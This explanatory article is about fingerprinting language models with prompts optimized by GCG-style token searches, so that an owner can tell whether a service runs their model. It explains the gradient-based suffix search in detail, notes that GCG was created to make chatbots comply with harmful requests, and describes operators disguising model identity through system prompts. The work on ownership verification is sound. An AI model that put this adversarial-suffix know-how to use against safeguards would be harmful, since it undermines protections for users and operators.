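# Optimized adversarial prompts that elicit a target answer from only one language model

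## What the prompt has to prove, and why simpler tests fail

A fingerprint prompt is a question with a string of odd characters attached, built so that one particular language model gives a preset answer (the target answer) and other models do not. A model's owner who suspects that a chatbot or paid service runs on their model can send it the prompt and check the reply. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the request "Give me a random number between 0 and 1000", followed by the characters `#js//e %[this[[`. The owner's model replies 314, while other models reply with some arbitrary number. If they chose evenly, that number would be 314 only about once in a thousand tries.

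Gibberish can have this effect because of the way a language model produces text. The model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; one of them joins the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

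in which each factor depends on everything before it, including characters that mean nothing to a human reader. The numbers that turn the preceding text into probabilities are the model's weights. Two models with different weights react differently to the same gibberish. Anyone who holds the weights can compute how likely "314" is after a given string, and can search, token by token, for a string that makes it likelier.

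The software that runs the model picks one token from these probabilities, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model computes a score z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If one token scores 2 points more than another, it is about 7 times as likely at T = 1, about 55 times at T = 0.5, and less than 3 times at T = 2. So if a prompt gives 314 a score only slightly above the alternatives, the model will produce a different answer on some draws, and more often at a high temperature.

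The model also receives more than the user's message. A service wraps the message in a chat template, fixed text that marks who is speaking and often includes a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. In an example from *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a description of a helpful assistant, then the user's question after the label "Human", then the label "Assistant", and continues from there. An outsider who tests the service controls only the question, but the rest of the template also affects the model's output probabilities.

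The weights can change too. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which lets a company adapt it for a fraction of the original training cost. Merging combines the weights of several models, pruning removes weights that contribute little, and quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Any of these operations produces a derived model, whereas an unrelated model is trained independently.

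The owner has the weights of the reference model, the one to be recognized, and can compute any of its output probabilities. The suspect model runs behind a service, so the owner can only send it messages and read its replies.

### Who needs the test

Many developers publish their models' weights under licences that attach conditions to their use. Meta's licence for Llama 2, as Gubri and colleagues noted, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly active users to request a separate licence. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) covers Kimi K2 and derivative works. It requires any product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The licence for the later Kimi K3, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, adds that businesses that host models for others, and whose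 revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months, need a separate agreement before any commercial use. Such terms are hard to enforce against a company that does not say whose model it runs.

Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, launched a model named Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. This came to light in March 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in an outgoing request. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base, which the company trained further on code and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work on coding tasks. Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, said that Cursor had access through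 an authorized commercial partnership, although VentureBeat left open whether the product had at first met the licence's attribution terms.

Fynn's method relied on an internal label that Cursor had neglected to hide, not on the model's answers. Cursor had blocked the same interception in its previous model and quickly did so in the new one. A licensor cannot count on another such slip, and informal guesses from a model's behaviour are unreliable. In the same month, an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on the model marketplace OpenRouter, and many people thought it was the next system from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Xiaomi then revealed that it was an early test build of its own, The Standard reported in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

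Leaks create the same need, and it is more acute because the person who took the weights has good reason to stay silent. On or about January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that users noticed its prompt format matched that of the French company Mistral, and some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then wrote that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized copy of an old model. Jin and colleagues later identified the file as Mistral-Medium, a name Mensch's statement did not use. In this case the files were public and the owner confirmed the leak. If the employee had instead put the model behind a chat service, the owner would have had only its replies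 as evidence.

Buyers also face a version of the problem, because resellers offer discounted access to models such as GPT-5 and the buyer cannot see which model answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 resold endpoints with LLMmap, a method that sends a fixed set of queries and compares the replies with a database of known models. For 11 of the 24, the closest match was not the advertised model; GPT-5 from two resellers resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. When the researchers ran LLMmap on six endpoints whose models they knew, it flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of decisions and accepted a substitute in 5%. Replies alone can therefore carry enough information to tell models apart if the questions bring it out, but the most obvious ones do not.

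### Asking the model its name

Gubri and colleagues first asked models who they were and who had designed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat answered correctly. Mixtral-8x7B, a Mistral model, said it was BlenderBot 3.0 from Facebook's research lab. Nous Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of Mixtral, said it was OpenAI's InstructGPT, and OpenChat 3.5 said it was GPT-4. The models probably learned the wrong names from fine-tuning on text that other models had written.

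The correct answers were easy to override because the operator of a service writes the system prompt. When a system prompt told both GPT models that they were Claude, made by Anthropic, and had never heard of OpenAI, they identified themselves as Claude. System prompts also got Llama-2-70B-chat to identify itself as ChatGPT or Claude.

Those were single conversations with models that are now old, and later results on self-naming are more mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) includes a test of four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They named the right model family in all but six of 320 trials, but never gave their exact model name. In *Just Ask* (2026), which covered a wider range of developers, 11 of 41 models named the wrong organization as their developer, most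 often OpenAI.

Models misidentify themselves more often when the question is indirect. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity inside stories, unrelated tasks and pictures, and followed up as many as three times when a model evaded them. MiniMax-M2.5 stated a wrong identity in the first person in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate was 61% for Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, and 11% for its successor, Kimi K2.6. These prompts push a model towards a wrong name, so the percentages do not measure how often an ordinary user would see one. They do show that some current models do not identify themselves reliably, and the drop between Kimi versions suggests that developers can improve this.

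Asking a model its name would not be a usable test even if models answered more accurately. A family name does not distinguish two versions of a model, and an operator who wants to hide which model is running can use the system prompt or fine-tuning to make it give another name.

### Asking for random digits

A language model asked for a random number picks some numbers more often than others. If each model had its own preferences, they could be used to identify it, and no operator would have thought to disguise them. Gubri and colleagues tested this by collecting 10,000 replies from each of several models to the request "Write a random string composed of 4 digits."

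Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B, all small open chat models, answered "1234" every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 1.3% of its replies. An owner of Vicuna-7B who got "1234" from an unknown service would have learned very little about whether it was running their model, because the other two open models always gave the same answer.

Llama-2-13B-chat looked more promising because it always answered "4529" under its default system prompt, but other system prompts changed the answer. It became "8273" with a system prompt for a marketing assistant, "4567" with one for formatting data, and "2341" with one for writing in the style of Shakespeare. Three others all led to "4289". None of these system prompts mentioned numbers. The answer depended on both the model and the system prompt, and the owner of the reference model does not know which system prompt is in use.

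The same researchers also considered scoring the suspect model's text by how improbable it is under the reference model. The scores for a model's own text and for other models' text overlapped considerably, and the method needed up to 512 tokens of output, while a number takes only a few.

An optimized string fixes the first fault of the digit test. The owner picks a random number that no model is known to favour, then searches for characters that make the reference model produce it. With four-digit targets and default settings, the three reference models in the TRAP experiments gave the chosen number in at least 95% of replies. The dependence on surrounding text is harder to remove, because the unknown system prompt still comes before the optimized string.

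### The same model, or a model made from it

Gubri and colleagues asked whether the suspect model is exactly the reference model, which is an identity check. Jin and colleagues asked whether the suspect model is the reference model or derives from it, which is a lineage check. Both can use an optimized question with a fixed target answer, but if a derived model gives that answer, it counts as an error in an identity check and a success in a lineage check.

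| What the suspect model is | In an identity check | In a lineage check |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model | A miss is an error | A miss is an error |
| A model derived from it | A hit is an error | A miss is an error |
| An unrelated model | A hit is an error | A hit is an error |

The question a test must answer depends on who is asking, as the leaked miqu file shows. Mensch wrote that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2. Mistral would have wanted to know whether the file was its own model, while Meta would have wanted to know whether it was derived from Llama 2, which Meta had made. Whether an altered copy counts as the same model is also partly a matter of convention. Quantization had changed the weights, so the leaked copy was strictly a derived model, but an identity check that rejected it for that reason would have been useless to Mistral. Gubri and colleagues therefore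 wanted their prompts to keep working after small changes that leave a model behaving much as before.

Identity checks have trouble with closely related models, such as another size of the same model or the next version in a series. Zhang and colleagues found two resellers whose "DeepSeek-Reasoner" matched DeepSeek-Chat, the version without extended reasoning. A test that couldn't tell these models apart would have cleared both resellers.

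A lineage check doesn't need to tell related models apart, because it looks for models related by descent. It can, however, miss a descendant that has changed a lot since its base model. A Cursor vice-president said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the computation that went into Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. A prompt built on Kimi K2.5 would have to keep some of its effect through all of that training. A false match is worse for the developer being checked, who is accused of copying a model after training one from scratch.

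Fine-tuning weakens some fingerprint prompts and leaves others intact, so a single reply is weak evidence of whether one model was derived from another. Jin and colleagues therefore send a whole list of prompts and record the hit rate, the share that draw the target answer. They compare that rate with the rates of unrelated models, and consider a high rate meaningless without this comparison. The comparison protects innocent developers only as well as the chosen unrelated models represent the models that owners might accuse.

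### Found and implanted fingerprints

All the prompts described so far exploit quirks that a model already has. An owner can also create one by altering the weights before release so that a secret trigger produces a chosen reply. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies both approaches as model fingerprinting, calling fingerprints based on existing quirks intrinsic and implanted ones invasive.

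*Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of implanting. Cui and colleagues wrote 132 trigger sentences that mix languages such as Bengali, Thai and Swedish, each with its own target reply. They then edited the model's weights so that the triggers produced the targets, under a constraint meant to preserve its English and Chinese knowledge. In Qwen3.5-9B, 99.6% of the triggers worked after the edit, but later changes to the model weakened the fingerprint. 4-bit quantization lowered that figure to 94.7%, fine-tuning on general instructions to 87.8%, and pruning 40% of the weights to 17.0%. In the smallest model they tried, with 0.8 billion weights, the same fine-tuning lowered it from 93.3% to 55.4%. Cui and colleagues measured a negligible loss of general ability, but they accept that every implanted fingerprint does the model some harm.

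The larger drawback is that an owner has to implant the trigger before the weights are released or leaked, and can do nothing for copies already in circulation. In contrast, the owner can search for an adversarial prompt afterward, as long as they still have the original weights. Jin and colleagues cite miqu as a case in which an owner may have had no chance to mark the model in time. The example is awkward because VentureBeat quoted Mensch describing the leaked copy as "watermarked", though he did not explain what the mark was or whether anyone could have detected it through a chat window.

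If an owner proves ownership in public by disclosing an implanted trigger, whoever holds the copy can train the response away, and the owner cannot plant another trigger in that copy. Disclosing a found prompt also ends its secrecy, but the owner can use the reference model to search for new ones.

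## Choosing the question and the target answer

Before searching for a fingerprint prompt, a model's owner has to choose a question and a target answer. This choice affects how often an unrelated model will give the target answer by accident, how hard it is to find a string that elicits it, and how much judgment it takes to tell whether a reply contains it. A long, arbitrary answer hardly ever comes up by accident but is harder to elicit reliably. A single letter is easy to recognize in a reply, but a model that guesses will often give it.

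Gubri and colleagues ask for a random string of N digits, a request with no right answer, so any number can serve as the target. They also specify that the reply "should only contain the random string". Jin and colleagues instead wrote 50 common-sense questions that nearly any model can answer, and chose a wrong answer to each as the target. For "Where does the sun rise?" the target is "The sun rises in the north." Their prompts start with the optimized string, followed by "simply answer:" to keep the reply short, and then the question.

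In both designs the owner picks an answer and then looks for a string that produces it. Tsai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *RoFL*, reversed the order. They start from a highly improbable prompt, partly random tokens and partly tokens that the reference model rates among the least likely to come next. One example mixes fragments of Russian, English and Chinese. They record the reply the model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step, and make that reply the target. The search then adjusts the prompt to make the reply even more likely. A 2026 revision of the paper calls the method RAFP.

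The fourth design uses multiple-choice questions. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) take the questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. They first ask the reference model each question without an optimized string and record the letter it chooses. The target is the letter to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and they discard the question if that probability is not low enough. The finished prompt consists of the optimized string, the question and a closing instruction to answer with one capital letter. Each reference model gets 20 prompts, five each from chemistry, engineering, health and physics.

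### How often another model gives the answer by accident

If other models chose evenly among the 10^N strings of N digits, each extra digit would make an accidental hit ten times rarer. Real models have favourites such as "1234", but drawing the target at random solves this problem on average. If another model gives the number a with probability p(a), its expected hit rate is

Σₐ 10⁻ᴺ · p(a) = 10⁻ᴺ · Σₐ p(a) ≤ 10⁻ᴺ,

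whatever its favourite numbers are. The sum can fall below 1 because some replies contain no valid number. A model that always says "1234" will match only one four-digit target in 10,000, but it will match that one every time, which is why the owner avoids known favourites.

The calculation assumes that the optimized string does not push other models towards the target, but sometimes it does. When Gubri and colleagues sent Guanaco-7B three-digit prompts optimized for Llama-2-7B-chat, it gave the target in 2.1% of replies, 21 times the chance rate. Wu and colleagues later applied the random-digit method to four newer reference models. For three of them, no unrelated model ever gave the target. With prompts optimized for Llama-3-8B, however, Vicuna-13B gave the target 56% of the time and Yi-6B 33%. Guessing cannot explain such rates, so the strings themselves probably steered these models to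 the answer.

The chance rate for a wrong answer to an easy question has to be measured, because no formula gives it. Asked where the sun rises, an unrelated model will say "north" only if the string disrupts its usual answer, "east". Jin and colleagues tested eight unrelated models with prompts built on Llama-2-7B, and the models gave between 0% and 4% of the target answers, or at most two out of 50. A model that answers wrongly has only three other compass points to give, so one "north" is weaker evidence than one matching four-digit number.

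Tsai and colleagues calculate a chance rate of (1/2,000)⁹, or 1.95 × 10⁻³⁰, for replies to improbable prompts by treating the reply as nine tokens, each equally likely to be any of 2,000. Actual replies are far less evenly spread. Several models might respond to gibberish in the same conventional way, for instance by asking what the user means, and such a reply, used as the target, would not distinguish them. In the experiments, five unrelated models never gave the target answers. That is a good result, but about ten prompts per model are too few to rule out a true rate of a few percent.

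A random guess among four letters matches the target 25% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, unrelated models gave the target answer on average between 10% of the time, with prompts built on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, and 31%, with prompts built on its base version. The rate can fall below 25% because other competent models also tend not to choose the letter that the reference model found least likely. It can exceed 25% if a strong string makes models in general more likely to choose the target. The selection rule may also raise the rate, because it compares the letters with the reference model's own answer and ignores the answer key. When a small model gets a question wrong, the letter it rates least likely may be the correct one, which better models will choose regardless of the string. A model that usually answers with one particular letter would also match every prompt with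 that target, so Wu and colleagues vary the target letters across the set.

A single matching letter is therefore almost no evidence, so the owner needs many prompts. Five matches in a row would happen by chance with probability 4⁻⁵, or 1 in 1,024, about the same as matching one three-digit number. The reference model also misses some of its own targets, and Mistral-7B gave only 12 of its 20. If its guesses were independent, a blind guesser would get 12 or more right about once in 1,000 attempts, so all 20 questions together would be about as strong evidence against blind guessing as one matching three-digit number. The owner would also have to set the passing score above what unrelated models reach, which may be more than 25%.

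### What a longer number costs

When the target is a string of random digits, the owner can make a chance match less likely by asking for more digits. Gubri and colleagues tested this trade-off on Llama-2-7B-chat by building 100 prompts for each length and collecting ten replies to each prompt. The false positive rate in the table is how often models other than the reference model give the target.

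| Digits | Hits among valid replies | Hit rate | Chance rate | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 991 of 998 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 940 of 987 | 95.2% | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 751 of 978 | 76.8% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Adding a fourth digit to the target lowers the hit rate by about four percentage points and cuts the false positive rate to a quarter. Adding a fifth lowers the hit rate by another 18 points, and its benefit is harder to judge. Gubri and colleagues report the observed false positive rate or the chance rate, whichever is larger. No other model gave any of the five-digit targets, so the 0.001% in the last row is the chance rate of 10⁻⁵, not a measured frequency.

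The experiment was too small to measure a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the 9,000 replies from the nine other models (1,000 each) would contain 0.09 hits on average. Even at a true rate of 1 in 3,000, there would be about a 5% chance of no hits. The result therefore shows only that the false positive rate is below roughly 0.03%, and even this bound is optimistic because ten replies to the same prompt are not independent.

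The hit rate falls by more than the extra digits alone would explain. A 99.3% hit rate on three digits corresponds to about 99.8% reliability per digit, which would give a hit rate of about 98.8% on five digits. The actual rate was 76.8%, so the search must have found weaker strings for the longer targets. The drop varied by model. At five digits, Guanaco-7B still reached 96.0% on its own prompts, while Vicuna-7B fell to 75.5%.

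Two three-digit targets may work better than one five-digit target. If matches on different prompts are independent, Llama-2-7B-chat would match both three-digit targets 98.6% of the time, and other models would do so about 0.007% of the time on average. Guanaco-7B, which matches single prompts 2.1% of the time, would match both 0.04% of the time. The owner would miss far fewer copies than with one five-digit prompt, and the false positive rate would be close to the lowest that the five-digit experiment could establish.

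### How hard other targets are to reach

A target taken from the model's own reply is easier for the search to reach, because the model already produces it. Tsai and colleagues compared their method with a standard search for a target fixed beforehand, using ten prompts per model. Their method had a hit rate of 100% on all four models, while the standard search had 25% on Llama 2 7B, 40% on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and 80% on Mistral 7B.

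The searches differed in more than the choice of target. The standard search stopped at its first success, whereas theirs continued until it had 20, and their main version also optimized the prompt on fine-tuned copies of the model. Without those copies, the hit rates were 100% on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and 80% on the other two. With other search settings, Gubri and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both reached at least 95% on Llama 2 models with targets they had fixed beforehand (random-number targets had at most four digits). Prompts can clearly be found for such targets, though the search may need to be more careful.

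Not every newer model has matched those rates. When Wu and colleagues used Jin and colleagues' method on four newer reference models, the models gave between 20% and 66% of their own target answers, compared with 98% for Llama-2-7B in the original work. The random-digit method still reached 92% or more on three of the four, but only 25% on Mistral-7B. Wu and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method and may have tuned them less carefully, but an owner should still check the hit rate on their own model before relying on either method.

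On the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, Wu and colleagues needed about 20 minutes of computing for each single-letter prompt, compared with 26 minutes for a wrong-answer prompt and over two hours for a random-digit prompt. Much of this gap comes from the search settings. The random-digit search ran for 1,500 steps and tried 512 changes at each, while the letter search ran for at most 200 steps, tried 128 changes at each, and stopped once the target was likely enough. The timings therefore do not show how much of the difference is due to the shorter answer. The letter prompts were also not always reliable. Llama-3-8B gave 13 of its 20 target letters, hardly more than Mistral-7B did.

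### Deciding whether a reply is a hit

Gubri and colleagues score a random-digit reply by looking for an unbroken run of N digits and comparing it with the target. The search aims at a whole sentence, such as "Sure, here is a random string of 3 digits: 314", but only the number is scored. A reply such as "3 1 4" contains no run of three digits and is invalid. The researchers exclude invalid replies from the hit rate. Counting them as misses would lower the four-digit rate from 95.2% to 94.0% and the five-digit rate from 76.8% to 75.1%. The difference could be larger for a service that often refuses to give a number.

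When the target is a wrong answer to a common-sense question, a person has to judge whether a reply matches it. Jin and colleagues count a reply if it opens with the target or something similar in meaning. They count "North." but not "The sun rises over the Atlantic Ocean to the north", which they judge not to match the target's meaning. Another reader might well accept the second reply, which would matter if an accused company disputed the count.

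Checking for a keyword is faster but cruder. Jin and colleagues checked only whether the first sentence contained the keyword when they tested many fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, and warned that this could overestimate or underestimate the hit rate. This rule would count both the sentence about the Atlantic and "The sun does not rise in the north" as hits.

For models whose replies vary between draws, Jin and colleagues also tried each prompt three times and counted a hit if any attempt succeeded. A prompt that works 30% of the time would then succeed about 66% of the time, and an accidental hit rate of 1% would become about 3%. These hit rates are not directly comparable with those of Gubri and colleagues, who count every valid reply separately. Two of the models Jin and colleagues tested had learned to reason step by step, and needed an extra instruction to reply with only the answer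 so that the same standard could apply.

The other two designs need no human reader. Tsai and colleagues require the suspect model's reply to be identical to the recorded one, so a single changed token makes it a miss. Wu and colleagues use a fixed program that reduces each reply to A, B, C, D or "invalid". They count invalid and ambiguous replies as misses and do not use another model to interpret them. Unclear replies can therefore make a derived model look unrelated, but they cannot raise an independent model's score.

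## Searching for the prompt token by token

Once the owner has chosen a question q and a target answer t, the remaining task is to find a string s that makes the reference model give t. To compare candidate strings, the owner computes the negative logarithm of the target's probability, known as the loss:

L(s) = −log p(t | q, s) = −Σᵤ log p(tᵤ | q, s, t₁, …, tᵤ₋₁),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the target's tokens. If the model gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole target has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. A target with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and a certain one has a loss of 0. Computing the loss does not require the model to write a reply. The owner places the target after the prompt, runs the model once (a forward pass), and reads off the probability of each target token.

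Developers train language models by gradient descent. They compute the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This does not work for a prompt, because a token cannot change slightly. The model's vocabulary has no token between numbers 5,000 and 5,001, and those two tokens may be unrelated words.

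Trying every string is also infeasible. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Even if the owner changed only one token of an existing 20-token string, they would have 640,000 possible swaps to test, each needing its own forward pass.

### One step of GCG

The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search starts from an arbitrary string and changes it over hundreds of steps, using the gradient at each step to choose which token swaps to try. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests, and Gubri and colleagues adapted it to fingerprint language models.

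GCG gets a gradient for tokens by writing the token lookup as a multiplication. A model normally looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers for every vocabulary entry, and this lookup has no gradient. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, gives the same list of numbers and does have a gradient. *ADAPT* (2026) explains this change of notation while searching for prompts that activate particular features inside a model.

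Let gᵢ,ᵥ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the entry for token v in the one-hot vector at position i. Replacing the current token c with v changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

ΔL ≈ gᵢ,ᵥ − gᵢ,꜀.

A single backward pass, which runs back through the model from the loss to the input, gives this estimate for all 640,000 swaps. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist the k most promising replacements at each position. It then draws a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists, measures the true loss of each with a forward pass, and keeps the best.

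In an invented example, the string has three tokens, `lamp`, `{{` and `over`, and the current loss is 4.0, which means the target has a probability of 1.8%. The shortlist has two replacements per position, six in total, and the random batch contains four of them.

| Position | Current token | Replacement | Estimated change in loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lamp` | `%[` | −1.9 | 4.6 |
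| 1 | `lamp` | `river` | −0.8 | not tried |
| 2 | `{{` | `Soil` | −1.2 | 2.9 |
| 2 | `{{` | `//` | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | `over` | `echo` | −1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | `over` | `ika` | −0.4 | not tried |

The replacement with the best estimate, `%[`, actually makes the target less likely. GCG instead chooses `Soil`, which raises the target's probability to 5.5%. The next step starts from `lamp`, `Soil`, `over` and computes a new gradient, because the effect of changing one token depends on the others.

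The forward passes matter a great deal in practice. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 prompt search methods. HotFlip, a 2018 method that makes the swap with the lowest estimated loss without measuring the actual loss, did significantly worse than all the others.

### How long to search

Gubri and colleagues search for a 20-token suffix. At each step they take the 256 most promising replacements at every position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps, and try a random 512 of them. They exclude tokens that could reveal the target number. They run the search for 1,500 steps, compared with 500 in the original GCG work, because they found that longer searches gave more reliable suffixes. Finding one prompt therefore means testing about 768,000 strings.

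The loss falls sharply in the first steps and slowly after that. The search continues even after the model starts giving the target, and at the end the researchers keep the string with the lowest loss. On average that string appeared between steps 1,172 and 1,261, depending on the model and the number of digits, so the last string was usually not the best. GCG adopts the best swap in each batch even if every swap raises the loss, so the string can get worse from one step to the next.

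A model with a lower loss than another does not always have a higher hit rate. With four-digit targets, the average loss was 0.069 on Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.155 on Guanaco-7B, yet Guanaco gave the target every time and Llama in 95.2% of valid replies. This is probably because the loss covers the opening words of the target sentence as well as the number, so a model that prefers a different opening can have a higher loss and still give the right number. Loss predicts hit rate better within one model. When the target grew from four digits to five, Llama's loss doubled to 0.140 and its hit rate fell.

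Testing a prompt repeatedly on the reference model is a more direct check. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping only their letter prompts that succeed in at least 80 to 95% of such trials. They call this check optional, and their prompts for Mistral-7B evidently fell short of that threshold.

Researchers disagree about whether a longer search makes a prompt more specific to one model. Zou and colleagues observed that running GCG for many steps can make a prompt less effective on other models. Gubri and colleagues therefore expected a longer search to make the prompt more specific, and they deliberately let the suffix overfit, or come to depend on peculiarities of the reference model.

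Wu and colleagues stop early for the opposite reason. They require the target's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to reach a minimum Γ, and end the search once

L(s) ≤ log(1 + e^(−Γ)).

The search stops when the target's probability reaches 88% with Γ = 2, or 95% with Γ = 3. On the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the strongest prompts also drew the target more often from unrelated models. The gap between derived and unrelated models was widest for prompts of intermediate strength. Strings of moderate length also separated the two groups better than very short or very long ones.

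Both could be right because the targets are so different. A strong prompt might easily push many models towards the letter B, but it seems unlikely to push them all towards 4713 unless it contains a hint. An owner using random digits therefore has less reason to stop early than one using letters, though the evidence from letters is still a reason to check strong prompts on unrelated models.

### Several swaps at once, under two templates

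Jin and colleagues start from 32 random tokens and optimize them over 256 rounds, which they call epochs. In each epoch, they shortlist the k = 128 most promising replacements for each position and draw b = 16 of those at random, so they try up to 512 single-token swaps.

After making the best swap, their search, unlike GCG, adds the best one from a different position, and continues for as long as the loss does not rise. If a swap raises the loss, the search undoes it and the epoch ends. In the invented example, `Soil` lowers the loss to 2.9. Suppose that adding `echo`, the best remaining swap at another position, lowers it to 2.4. The search keeps both and tries `%[` at the first position. If this raises the loss to 3.0, the search goes back to `lamp`, `Soil`, `echo`. One epoch has then raised the target's probability from 1.8% to 9%, compared with 5.5% for a single GCG step, and the extra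 swaps took only two more evaluations.

The gain depends on how well the swaps combine. The search ranks each swap by the loss it measured when that swap was the only change, but two good swaps can interfere with each other. It measures the loss again after adding each swap, so it doesn't keep bad combinations and, unlike GCG, never ends a round with a worse string than it started with.

Jin and colleagues also changed the loss. Because the owner does not know the suspect model's chat template, the search adds up the loss over a set H of templates:

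L_H(s) = Σₕ −log p(t | h[s, q]),

where h[s, q] is the text that the model receives when template h surrounds the string and question. They used two templates. One introduces a chat between a curious human and an AI assistant, and the other introduces an instruction and asks for a response that completes it.

Adding the logarithms favours strings that work under both templates. A string that gives the target a probability of 90% under one template and 1% under the other has a total loss of 4.7. A string that gives it 50% under both has a total loss of 1.4, although its average probability is only slightly higher.

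For comparison, Jin and colleagues built prompts with an older search, ARCA, using only the first template. With these prompts, Llama-2-7B gave 94% of the targets under that template but 64% under the second. With their own prompts, optimized on both templates, it gave 98% under each. With GCG prompts, also optimized on both, it gave 96% under the first and 90% under the second. The searches differ in other ways too, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of a second template, but ARCA's drop shows how closely a prompt can depend on the template used in the search.

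### Why the string must survive as text

The search works with token numbers, but the owner can only send text to a chat service. The service's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may not recover the same tokens from that text. Suppose the search puts the token `sun` next to the token `rise`. As text they become "sunrise", and if the vocabulary contains that word as a single token, the tokenizer may use it instead. The model then receives a different sequence from the one the owner optimized, and the probability of the target answer can change completely.

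Jin and colleagues prevent this by requiring every candidate string x to satisfy

x = encode(decode(x)),

where decode turns tokens into text and encode turns text back into tokens. They remove candidates that fail before computing any losses, so the check saves forward passes as well as protecting the result.

How often the problem arises depends on the text. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hidden messages in model output, cites Yan and Murawaki's measurements on text written by Llama 2 7B. Fewer than 0.3% of tokens typically changed, but at least one changed in 33.6% of 200-token passages. If tokens changed independently at the rate implied by the 33.6% figure, about 6% of 32-token strings would contain a changed token.

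Optimized strings are probably much more vulnerable than ordinary text, because the search puts tokens side by side that rarely occur together. The prefixes of Jin and colleagues are a particularly difficult case because they consist only of word fragments, with no spaces to separate neighbouring tokens. One begins "igoavenquestcionesTasksIND", which a tokenizer could split in many ways.

*Look It Up* only checks that the number of tokens stays the same, which is enough to keep the bits of its hidden message aligned. A fingerprint prompt needs a stricter test that the tokens themselves stay the same, because they can change without changing in number, and models do not reliably treat two tokenizations of a text alike. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) proposes extra training to make a model respond to a prompt the same way however it is tokenized.

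A prompt that passes the check on the reference model's tokenizer may still be split into different tokens by a derived model's tokenizer, for example if a developer has added tokens to the vocabulary to adapt the model to another language.

### Searching on several models

An owner with more than one model may want a single prompt that identifies any of them. GCG can search for one by adding up the models' losses and gradients, but the models must share a tokenizer. Each model's gradient is a table with a row for every position and a column for every vocabulary token. If column 5,000 stands for "river" in one model and "echo" in another, adding the two columns is meaningless. The string must also split into the same sequence of tokens for every model, or the rows won't match either.

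Gubri and colleagues optimized shared prompts on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, which use the same tokenizer. With four-digit targets, Vicuna gave the target in 84.8% of replies and Guanaco in 81.8%, compared with 97.0% and 100% for prompts optimized on each model alone. None of the other eight models gave any of the targets. A shared prompt is therefore somewhat less reliable, and a reply with the target could have come from either of the two models.

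Optimizing on one model under two templates avoids the tokenizer problem, since both templates are used with the same tokenizer. Jin and colleagues ran GCG this way in their comparison, treating Llama-2-7B with each template as a separate model. Joint optimization over a model and its fine-tuned descendants also works as long as fine-tuning left the tokenizer unchanged.

### What a search costs

Jin and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to build each prompt for Llama-2-7B on one Nvidia A10G, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a full set of 50 prompts would take about 75 hours, or less if the owner ran several searches in parallel. The researchers considered this inefficient but acceptable, because the owner builds the prompts only once and checking a suspect model takes very little computing.

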